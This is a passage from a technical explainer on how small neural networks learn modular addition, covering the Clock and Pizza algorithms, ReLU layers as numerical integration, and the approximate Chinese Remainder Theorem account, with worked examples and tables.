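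The largest gap in the explanation concerns multiplication. Attention accounts for part of it. Head 0 gives a and b weights of roughly 0.5 + g and 0.5 − g, where g is close to a multiple of cos(wa) − cos(wb), plus a similar term in sines, at frequency 35. If the head extracts sin(wa) from one token and sin(wb) from the other, its output includes g times the difference between them. Leaving out the sine term in g, that product is proportional to

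(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)) = ½sin(2wa) + ½sin(2wb) − sin(w(a + b)).

The last term is the negative of the sine that the Clock needs, and later weights can correct the sign. Head 2 does the same at frequency 52. The other two heads carry almost identical information and have opposite attention patterns, so whatever extra weight one gives to a, the other gives to b. Together they pass on the waves for a and b without multiplying them. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this only compensates for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small.

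The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come almost entirely from the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues showed that for 433 of the layer's 512 neurons, a formula with waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. They did not derive how ReLU creates these products. In their simpler network, He and colleagues found a clue by replacing ReLU after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is no better than guessing for p = 23. Since ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, the |x| term evidently creates the products.

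This gap leaves room for a rival explanation, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a published transformer that had been used as an example of the Clock. At a given frequency, the inputs to its neurons filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle do, whereas adding the angles would have kept them on the circle itself. They conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Because their finding concerns the inputs to the neurons, it is stronger evidence against a version of the Clock in which attention has already added the angles than against the version described by Nanda and colleagues, in which the MLP layer does part of the addition.

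### What the network receives as input

The network receives each number as a label rather than a quantity. The token for 37 is a list with a 1 in the position reserved for 37 and zeros everywhere else. Descriptions of this work often say that a network takes two numbers and adds them with Fourier transforms, which is misleading because it implies that the network starts with quantities, and so makes the method sound needlessly roundabout.

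It is more natural to think of each input as a function on the numbers 0 to p − 1 that is zero except for a single spike. The network has to turn a spike at a and a spike at b into a spike at a + b. Mathematicians call this operation convolution. For two functions f and g it is defined by

(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(t − s)g(s),

with t − s taken modulo p. If f has its spike at a and g has its spike at b, the only nonzero term is the one with s = b and t − s = a, so the result is a spike at t = a + b. The Fourier transform turns every convolution into separate multiplications, one for each frequency, and it is essentially the only change of coordinates that does so. For a system that starts from spikes and is good at weighted sums, working with waves is close to the obvious choice.

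This argument may be too broad, though. Ordinary addition is also a convolution of spikes, yet a network could do it more simply by converting each token back into a size and adding the sizes. That is harder in modular addition because the answers wrap around, as a circle does. The wrap-around is probably as important to the explanation as the convolution.

The useful circle depends on the operation. For multiplication modulo a prime, it orders the nonzero numbers as successive powers of a fixed number instead of in their usual order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and they repeat every four steps. The product of 4 and 3 can therefore be computed by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Earlier researchers had looked for waves over the numbers in their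 usual order in transformers trained on multiplication, and reported that all frequencies were present, with no clear sparse structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses waves over the exponents instead.

### Why training produces waves

Gradient-based training is not guaranteed to find waves just because they suit the task. He et al. explain how it can, using their attention-free network trained on the whole addition table. They assumed very small starting weights and neurons that square their input for the mathematical analysis.

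Each neuron has one list of input weights and one list of output weights. At the start both lists are random, so they contain a little of every frequency. For a given frequency, let α be the size of the input wave and φ its phase, and let β and ψ be the size and phase of the output wave. The neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), times α. Squaring this produces several terms, including cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). An output wave in c with phase 2φ is in step with that term and raises the logit of the right answer. The mismatch D = 2φ − ψ therefore measures how far the neuron is from being useful at this frequency. While the weights are small, the sizes grow at approximately these rates:

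rate of growth of α ≈ 2pαβ cos D

rate of growth of β ≈ pα² cos D

Training also shifts the phases so that D approaches zero. Better alignment makes the waves grow faster, and larger waves align faster. The frequencies within a neuron do not affect one another at this stage. A frequency that starts with large waves and a small mismatch soon dwarfs the others. He and colleagues compare the random starting values to lottery tickets, and prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability.

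In He and colleagues' experiments with ReLU, the final phases lay almost exactly on the line ψ = 2φ, as the theory for squaring neurons predicts. ReLU also introduces small components at multiples of the winning frequency, and they prove that the component at the r-th multiple shrinks at least as fast as 1/r². *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that one frequency per neuron also survives in a generalized form of modular addition.

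He and colleagues built waves into their account by choosing to break the weights down into frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data instead. For a fixed a, the addition table matches each b with a + b, which shifts the whole list of numbers by a places. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, and waves are the only functions that every shift preserves in this way. With small starting weights, these shifts determine the main part of each training step, so training acts on each frequency separately. Neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough to overcome weight decay then shrink towards zero.

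Both accounts concern networks without attention, and they explain why each neuron uses a single frequency better than why a transformer uses so few frequencies overall. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron settles on a frequency independently, and the 512 neurons together cover all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues kept five of the 56 available frequencies. Its neurons all read from one shared embedding of 128 numbers, so their frequencies may not be independent, but neither theory covers that case.

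## The Pizza algorithm and the MLP layer as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how an MLP layer, which can only add, scale and apply ReLU, computes products of waves. Later researchers worked out much of the answer in a simpler transformer that adds numbers somewhat differently.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention weights, so each head mixed a and b in equal parts and could not multiply them together. Both kinds learned to add perfectly, and the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely placed the numbers on circles. But in the network with constant attention, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b, even though the correct answer depends only on a + b.

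### Averaging two points on a circle

As in the Clock algorithm, let w = 2πk/p, so that the number a sits at angle wa on the unit circle. Constant attention gives the MLP layer the average of the points for a and b. Two standard identities give its coordinates:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of a + b, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Pairs with the same remainder share a line. Here are the three ways to get 2 modulo 5, with k = 1:

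| Pair | Midpoint | Angle | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.309, 0.951) | 72° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | (0.095, 0.294) | 72° | 0.309 |
| 3 + 4 | (−0.250, −0.769) | 252° | 0.809 |

Doubling 72° gives 144°, the position of the number 2. Doubling 252° gives 504°, which is the same position because it is 144° plus a full turn. Each possible answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza algorithm.

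The network still has to double the angle. It could do so exactly by multiplying, since cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, but absolute values do nearly as well. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| equals cos 2t at every multiple of 45° and is never more than 0.17 away from it. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Doubling the angle this way leaves the distance from the centre unchanged, so the score for a possible answer c is approximately

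|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues prove that some such factor is unavoidable if a neuron's input is a sum of the sines and cosines of a and b, with the same weights for a as for b.

They also give a small version of the algorithm that uses four absolute values per frequency. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, it gives these scores:

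| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Ideal Pizza | −0.654 | 0.250 | 0.809 | 0.250 | −0.654 |
| Pizza with four absolute values | −0.519 | 0.176 | 0.628 | 0.212 | −0.497 |

The last row is only roughly proportional to the others, but 2 still gets the highest score.

### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The Pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Their sums are 8 and 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the midpoint gives no information about the answer.

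With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite. The factor |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| is never zero, because that would require 2k(a − b), which is even, to be an odd multiple of 59. The factor is smallest when k(a − b) leaves a remainder of 29 or 30 when divided by 59. It then equals sin(π/118), or about 0.027, so the frequency contributes less than 3% of what it contributes when a = b.

Using several frequencies helps because their weak pairs differ. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on 3, 17 and 44, which give these factors:

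| Difference between a and b | k = 3 | k = 17 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.237 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.931 | 0.133 |
| 26 | 0.530 | 0.027 | 0.339 |

When Zhong and colleagues removed everything except one circle from the constant-attention network's embedding, overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and accuracy at particular values of a − b fell to zero. In the network with ordinary attention, the same operation produced errors that did not depend on a − b. For each isolated circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

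### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two metrics for automatically distinguishing Pizza networks from Clock networks. One, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a small change to a's embedding affects a logit in the same way as the same change to b's. It does in a Pizza network, because the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, but in a Clock network the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other number. The metric averages the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

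Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit is unrelated to a − b. It is the average standard deviation of the logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value of 0 means that a − b completely determines the logit. The two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85, and Zhong and colleagues regard anything below about 0.4 as typical of Pizza. In an ideal Clock the logit would not vary and the metric would be 0 divided by 0, so for Clock networks it reflects only their imperfections.

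Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying an attention rate from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). In one-layer networks with circular embeddings, Pizza predominated at low rates and Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition that came at a higher rate in wider networks. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, because attention weights remain single numbers. In line with this trend, they obtained a Pizza network with ordinary attention, after several attempts, at a width of 1,024, eight times their usual width.

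Attention therefore allows a network to multiply, but trained networks do not always do so. Many networks also fall outside the classification. Among networks that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

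The metrics also depend on how a network receives its inputs. Zhong and colleagues found very high distance irrelevance in one-layer networks without attention that receive a and b side by side, with separate weights for each. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also trained networks without attention on side-by-side inputs, and concluded in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) that none that grokked used the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who argue that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm, found that neurons in the published Clock network also respond most strongly when a and b are close.

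### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons that served one circle in a related network. They plotted the neurons' combined output and found that it closely followed a wave at twice the angle. This confirmed that the layer doubles angles but did not explain why these weights produce that result.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found the explanation by describing each neuron with a frequency and a phase. The paper's main network was a constant-attention transformer with 512 neurons, which added modulo 59 with perfect accuracy using frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most neurons had one main frequency, which explained more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variance in its output weights. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, as in the attention-free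 network of He and colleagues. For frequency 12, a straight line through the phases explained more than 99% of their variance.

A neuron with phase φ therefore receives an input proportional to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(s + φ), where s = w(a + b)/2.

Each neuron's output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the neuron raises the score of the answer that matches the sums it responds to most strongly.

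A single neuron is a crude guide, since it responds to a wide range of sums and supports a wide range of answers. Now suppose that a frequency has infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for all of them, their total contribution to the logit for c is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ, with φ running from −π to π.

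This integral has an exact value, which takes three steps to find:

1. Replace s + φ with θ and write D for 2s − wc. The output wave becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The limits can stay the same because everything repeats after a full turn.
2. The sine term contributes nothing. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the two halves of the integral cancel.
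3. ReLU(cos θ) is zero beyond a quarter turn on either side, which leaves cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2. Since cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin² θ, this integral is the change in sin θ − (2/3) sin³ θ, which is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.

The total is therefore (2/3) cos(2s − wc), or (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock score times a constant. If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, each neuron receives −cos(s + φ) instead. This is equivalent to adding half a turn to φ, which changes 2φ by a full turn and leaves the integral the same. The factor to restore is therefore the absolute value |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and multiplying by it gives the Pizza logit.

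### Neurons as rectangles

A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it computes a sum instead of an integral. Yip and colleagues sort the neurons of one frequency by phase and draw a rectangle for each. The rectangle's height is the value of the function inside the integral at that neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's input and output weights. The rectangles' total area approximates the area under the curve, with areas below the axis counted as negative. This is quadrature, like the earlier estimate of the area under x².

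Take eight neurons with equal weights and phases 45° apart, and consider the correct answer, for which the integral is 2/3, or about 0.667. Suppose that one neuron sits exactly at the peak of the curve:

| θ | −180° | −135° | −90° | −45° | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(cos θ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| cos 2θ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
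| Height of rectangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rectangle is 2π/8 wide, so the total area is 0.785, which is 18% too high. When the sum puts the peak midway between two neurons, the estimate is 0.601, which is 10% too low. With 64 neurons, the two estimates become 0.6683 (0.24% too high) and 0.6659 (0.12% too low). Eight times as many neurons make the error roughly 75 times smaller.

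Each neuron's output weights form a wave of the same frequency over the possible answers, so their total is also a wave of that frequency, however few neurons there are. Approximation error can only change the total wave's height or shift its peak. The places on the circle are 2π/59 apart, so the network picks a neighbouring place if the peak shifts by more than π/59, or about 0.053 radians. With eight neurons, the shift can reach 0.055 radians, just enough to make some answers wrong if the network has no other frequencies. With 64 neurons, the shift is at most about 0.0001 radians, so the layer still approximates the integral, but the error is too small to change the answer.

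The trained neurons' phases are less evenly spaced. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases was 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues describe this as roughly uniform, but randomly scattered phases would have gaps about as variable. Yet about 116 random phases with equal weights would typically produce an error of around 20%, far more than the network's. The rectangles' different widths probably compensate for much of the uneven spacing.

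### How large the error is

To bound the approximation error, Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so they can treat it separately, and it integrates to zero at the main frequency. For the |x| part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within any rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these limits over all the rectangles bounds the total error, with an extra term for output phases that are not exactly doubled. This is a compact proof because it requires only one pass through the list of neurons to cover all 3,481 input pairs.

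The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral. An error bound of 1 would be useless, because guessing zero would also give an error of 1.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error measured on every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are at least ten times as large as the measured errors, partly because the method adds up the worst possible error in each rectangle, while many of the actual errors cancel. Even for 64 perfectly spaced neurons, the error bound from the slope argument would be 23% at the peak, about a hundred times the actual error.

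Bounds below 1 support the interpretation, but they do not prove that the network adds correctly. Suppose the four frequencies have equal weight, scale each wave to a height of 1, and take a pair with a = b, so that no wave is weakened. The ideal margin is then about 2.1, so the half-margin argument works only if the error in each logit is below about 1.05. The four proven bounds together allow an error of about 1.4, which is too large, although the measured errors add up to less than 0.2. The bound also omits some smaller parts of the network, which Yip and colleagues leave for future work.

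The same analysis was repeated on 150 more transformers trained from different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. In 78 of those 100 networks, the doubling of phases was clear (R² above 0.9) at every main frequency. Across the 100 networks, all the measured integration errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the 358 main frequencies. Numerical integration is therefore common with this training set-up, but it describes some networks better than others.

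### Secondary frequencies

Yip and colleagues trained a network that should have used the Pizza algorithm, but the Clock formula described its logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. When they kept only the contribution of the |x| part of ReLU, the Pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for Clock. Something in the x/2 part was making the logits less dependent on a − b.

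They traced it to a smaller wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12, for example, also carried some of frequency 24. The phase of this second wave was about 2φ + π, which makes it proportional to

cos(2wa + 2φ + π) + cos(2wb + 2φ + π) = −2 cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b) + 2φ).

This already contains the angle w(a + b), so nothing needs to double it. The x/2 part of ReLU passes it on, and combining it with the output wave cos(wc + 2φ) over all phases gives a contribution proportional to

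−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the correction term supports the correct answer where the Pizza term is weakest. When a = b, the correction counts against the correct answer, but the Pizza term is at full strength there. With a correction a quarter the size of the main term, roughly the proportion that Yip and colleagues measured, the combined height of the wave ranges from about 0.28 to 0.75, compared with 0.027 to 1 without the correction.

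Zhong and colleagues had found the same formula in their constant-attention network, where the embedding contained three main circles and extra ones they called accompanying pizzas. The extra circles cannot do the task alone, because their contribution to each logit is the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b. By themselves they reached 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from the trained network lowered accuracy only to 99.7%, so their main effect is to widen the margin on difficult pairs. About 84% of neurons in the 151 networks had a secondary frequency at twice the main one, so the correction is common in this kind of network.

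### An exact identity, evaluated approximately

In Yip and colleagues' account, the integral equals (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)) exactly for all real values, and the network approximates it to within a few percent by adding up the areas of a few hundred rectangles.

Although any long sum can be drawn as a row of rectangles, calling this one an integral is informative because the neurons fall along a single variable, the phase, and their contributions change smoothly with it. One formula can therefore replace over a hundred neurons, with an error that Yip and colleagues can measure and bound. In an earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) argued that this contradicts the view of neurons as on-off switches that detect features, since the neurons jointly produce a continuous quantity.

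The approximation comes from the corner in ReLU. As He and colleagues prove, if neurons squared their inputs, the unwanted terms would cancel exactly for a finite, balanced set of phases. Three neurons with phases 120° apart would be enough for one frequency. ReLU's corner produces waves at infinitely many multiples of the main frequency, and a finite set of equally weighted, evenly spaced neurons can't cancel them all. Squaring would still leave a factor that depends on a − b. With that factor, in a network that used every frequency, the wrong answers 2a and 2b would get peaks half as high as the correct answer's.

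Even with infinitely many neurons, the Pizza algorithm would fail the test for discrete states. Modulo 5, 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 both produce a vector pointing towards 2, but the first has length 1 and the second 0.309. Swapping their activations would change the size of the logits but not which logit is highest. The vector's direction represents the remainder, but its length still depends on a − b, which an exact procedure for addition would have discarded.

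If the layer is integrating numerically, wider layers should be more accurate. Yip and colleagues did not test this, because all their networks had 512 neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves a related result, that the probability of the network giving the right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof assumes ReLU neurons whose phases for a and b are random and independent, and whose output phase is the sum of the two. Averaging over the two independent phases also removes the dependence on a − b, so the logits approach the pure Clock form even though no neuron multiplies anything.

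## Exact cosets, approximate cosets and whether there is one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues presented the Clock and the Pizza as two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem gives an exact, symbolic way to break a modular sum into smaller ones. How closely the trained networks resemble it depends on what "approximate" means.

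### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. Instead of adding 50 and 51 directly, we can work with their remainders:

| | 50 | 51 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remainder after division by 13 | 11 | 12 | 23, which leaves 10 |

The answer to 50 + 51 modulo 91 must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so it is one of the thirteen numbers 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87. It must also leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, so it is one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists, and it matches direct addition, since 50 + 51 is 101, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 91.

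The theorem guarantees exactly one such number if the smaller moduli have no common factor. If two numbers had the same pair of remainders, their difference would be a multiple of both 7 and 13, and therefore of 91. No two numbers from 0 to 90 differ by that much, so the 91 numbers match up one to one with the 91 possible pairs of remainders.

Each of the two lists is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by a divisor of the modulus. A network could use this method with 20 detectors, one for each of the 7 + 13 possible remainders of the sum. If each detector added 1 to the logits of the numbers in its coset, the correct answer would score 2, 18 wrong answers would score 1, and the other 72 would score 0. This would be a symbolic algorithm, because the remainders are discrete and the same rules apply to every sum.

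The method doesn't help when the modulus is a prime, such as 59 or 113, or a power of two, such as 64, because neither can be written as a product of smaller coprime numbers.

### From exact to approximate cosets

A neuron that follows a wave can respond to exact cosets if the wave's frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 7 is cos(2π · 7a/91) = cos(2πa/13), which depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 13. In general, a wave of frequency f modulo n has n/g distinct positions, where g is the largest common factor of f and n. When n is prime, g is 1 for every frequency, so each number has its own position.

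To show what changes, McCracken and colleagues compare a wave of frequency 11 for the moduli 66 and 67. These are its values at the first few multiples of 6:

| a | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π · 11a/66) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cos(2π · 11a/67) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.930 | 0.892 |

Modulo 66, a neuron that receives this wave responds identically to all multiples of 6. Modulo 67, each step of 6 moves slightly further from the peak, so the neuron responds similarly but not identically to numbers a few steps apart. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as the set of numbers within some number of these steps from a given number. The step size d is the number for which f · d leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, with an adjustment if f and n share a factor. Here d is 61, which is the same as a step of −6 modulo 67.

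The definition allows any number of steps, so an approximate coset can be very large. Modulo 67, the wave stays positive for 16 steps in each direction, which covers 33 of the 67 numbers. Modulo 66, the wave is positive on three whole cosets, which together also contain 33 numbers. To pick out only one coset, the neuron would have to subtract a constant from its input, such as 0.5.

### Simple neurons

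McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its weights follow three waves of the same frequency:

- its input from a is cos(2πf(a − s)/n)
- its input from b is cos(2πf(b − t)/n)
- its output weight for answer c is α cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n), where α is a positive constant.

The neurons that Yip and colleagues described, whose output phase was twice their input phase, are the special case in which s = t.

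A simple neuron receives the most input when a = s and b = t, and it most strongly supports s + t, the correct answer for that pair. If a is i steps from s and b is j steps from t, the correct answer is i + j steps from s + t, so the neuron still supports it when i and j are small. From this, McCracken and colleagues derive a theorem that simple neurons in the first layer activate on an approximate coset containing the correct answer, and that neurons in later layers activate on combinations of approximate cosets.

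The theorem is weaker than it sounds. For example, a neuron with f = 11, n = 67 and s = t = 0 activates on 23 + 23, because 23 is 15 steps from 0 and the neuron receives 2 cos(80.6°), or about 0.33. The correct answer, 46, is 30 steps from 0, where the output weight is about −0.95α, so the neuron lowers the correct answer's logit. The approximate coset includes 46 only because the definition allows so many steps. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, so the claim that needs evidence is that trained neurons are sinusoidal.

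### How many frequencies a network needs

The exact method finds the one number that two cosets share. A network of simple neurons instead adds up waves and chooses the answer with the highest total. The difference matters even when the cosets are exact. Modulo 91, waves of frequencies 7 and 13 together give the correct answer a score of 2, but an answer 14 away scores 1.885. The margin is only 0.115, whereas it would be 1 with the 20 detectors. Adding more frequencies helps here, even though the two remainders already determine the answer.

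McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies are enough. As in the Clock algorithm, each additional frequency makes it less likely that some wrong answer scores highly on nearly all of them. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, each with a wave of height 1. For the margin to exceed δm with probability at least ρ, they require

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

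For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.455 + 3.219 = 12.674 and the denominator is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447. The ratio is 5.18, so the network needs six frequencies for a 90% chance that the margin is more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. Doubling the modulus would raise the ratio by only about 0.57, because n appears inside a logarithm.

The last step of the derivation uses a rough approximation that makes the requirement stricter. Without it, the same argument gives these estimates for n = 113 and δ = 0.1:

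| Number of frequencies | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the margin is too small | 44% | 11% | 3% | 0.8% |

By this calculation, five frequencies are enough. Neither number is a strict guarantee, because the derivation also replaces each cosine wave with a parabola, which slightly overstates the margin. McCracken and colleagues describe their model as a heuristic and say that the result depends heavily on δ and ρ. For example, with δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, the requirement is m > ln n, which means m > 4.7 when n = 113.

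Trained networks can work with fewer frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and five. If the five in their main network had equal weights, the margin would be 48% of the correct answer's score. Networks also don't learn frequencies at random. Across 100,000 networks trained modulo 91, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. This makes sense if the margin matters, because frequencies 1 and 2 both give high scores to the numbers next to the correct answer.

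In experiments with moduli from 3 to 4,999, the number of frequencies in the networks grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and it grew for both prime and composite moduli. The need for a margin explains this growth better than the Chinese Remainder Theorem, with which McCracken and colleagues see a parallel. The theorem splits a sum modulo n into at most about log n smaller sums, but their number depends on the factors of n rather than its size. There are two for 91 and only one for 64 or any prime.

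### What the trained networks have in common

The evidence that neurons are sinusoidal is much stronger than the evidence for the parallel with the theorem. McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. In networks with one to four hidden layers and no attention, accuracy stayed at 100% for most combinations. The same kind of wave fitted the first MLP layer of transformers well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

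Yip and colleagues found a secondary frequency in most neurons of networks with 512 neurons. When McCracken and colleagues increased the width to about 16,000 neurons, secondary frequencies became less common, and a single wave described the neurons' inputs better. Adding neurons therefore brings these networks closer to the idealised formula, as one would expect of a numerical approximation.

They also explained some of the odd curves that Zhong and colleagues had not analysed. A two-dimensional plot of the embedding shows a circle if both axes follow the same frequency. If one axis follows frequency 35 and the other frequency 8, the numbers lie along a looping curve instead, although the network may still have a separate circle for each frequency.

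The number of frequencies a network learned depended strongly on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every available frequency, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, every architecture more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets than ones that don't. In networks without attention, frequencies 22 and 33 also needed fewer neurons. The wave of frequency 33 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. If one neuron receives the sum of the waves for a and b, and another receives the negative of that sum, their combined output is 2 when a + b is even and 0 when it is odd, so this part of the calculation can be exactly discrete.

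However, networks without attention learned all frequencies about equally often modulo 91, as they did for the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues say this lack of preference led them to propose approximate cosets, yet they also cite the preference modulo 66 as strong evidence for the approximate theorem. Neither result is much of a test of the theory if both support it.

### Is the shared template an algorithm?

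In a follow-up study, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried to settle how Clock and Pizza are related by comparing the phases s and t. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency respond to two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, and these sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons respond to four quantities, the cosine and sine for each of a and b, which form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

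They trained hundreds of one-layer networks modulo 59. In the transformers, the phases were nearly always equal or close, and their distribution was almost the same with constant attention as with ordinary attention. Networks that simply added the embeddings of a and b had similar phases. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side had clearly different phases. In one example of that kind, four coordinates each explained about 25% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, while in examples of the other three kinds, two coordinates together explained more than 99%.

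This is good evidence that attention makes less difference than Zhong and colleagues thought, at least at the neurons' inputs, but it leaves open how the logits behave. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the ordinary-attention network they examined, the resulting errors did not depend on a − b, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in that same network.

They also argue that the disc and the torus belong to one family, because adding the two cosines and the two sines turns the torus into a disc, but this addition loses information. The disc, unlike the torus, has the Pizza algorithm's weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Predicting which sums will fail when a frequency is missing therefore requires knowing whether a network uses the disc or the torus.

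McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph of linked points that programmers can implement with different data structures. But breadth-first search specifies the order in which to visit the points, so anyone can check an implementation step by step. The approximate theorem specifies that each neuron follows a wave, that a network uses a modest number of frequencies, and that the waves add up to a peak at the correct answer. It does not specify how the network gets from waves in a and b to a wave in a + b, or whether the logits depend on a − b, and Clock and Pizza differ in both respects.

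The template excludes some methods, such as using a lookup table or adding two magnitudes and subtracting the modulus when necessary. It describes a real similarity between networks, but it is too loose to count as an algorithm in the sense of fixed rules that someone could trace from input to output. For a prime modulus, it also lacks the exact remainders that made the original theorem symbolic.

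### Permutations: matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns groups, of which modular addition is one example. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo every element. The permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, which has 120 elements. Unlike addition, combining two permutations usually gives a result that depends on which is applied first.

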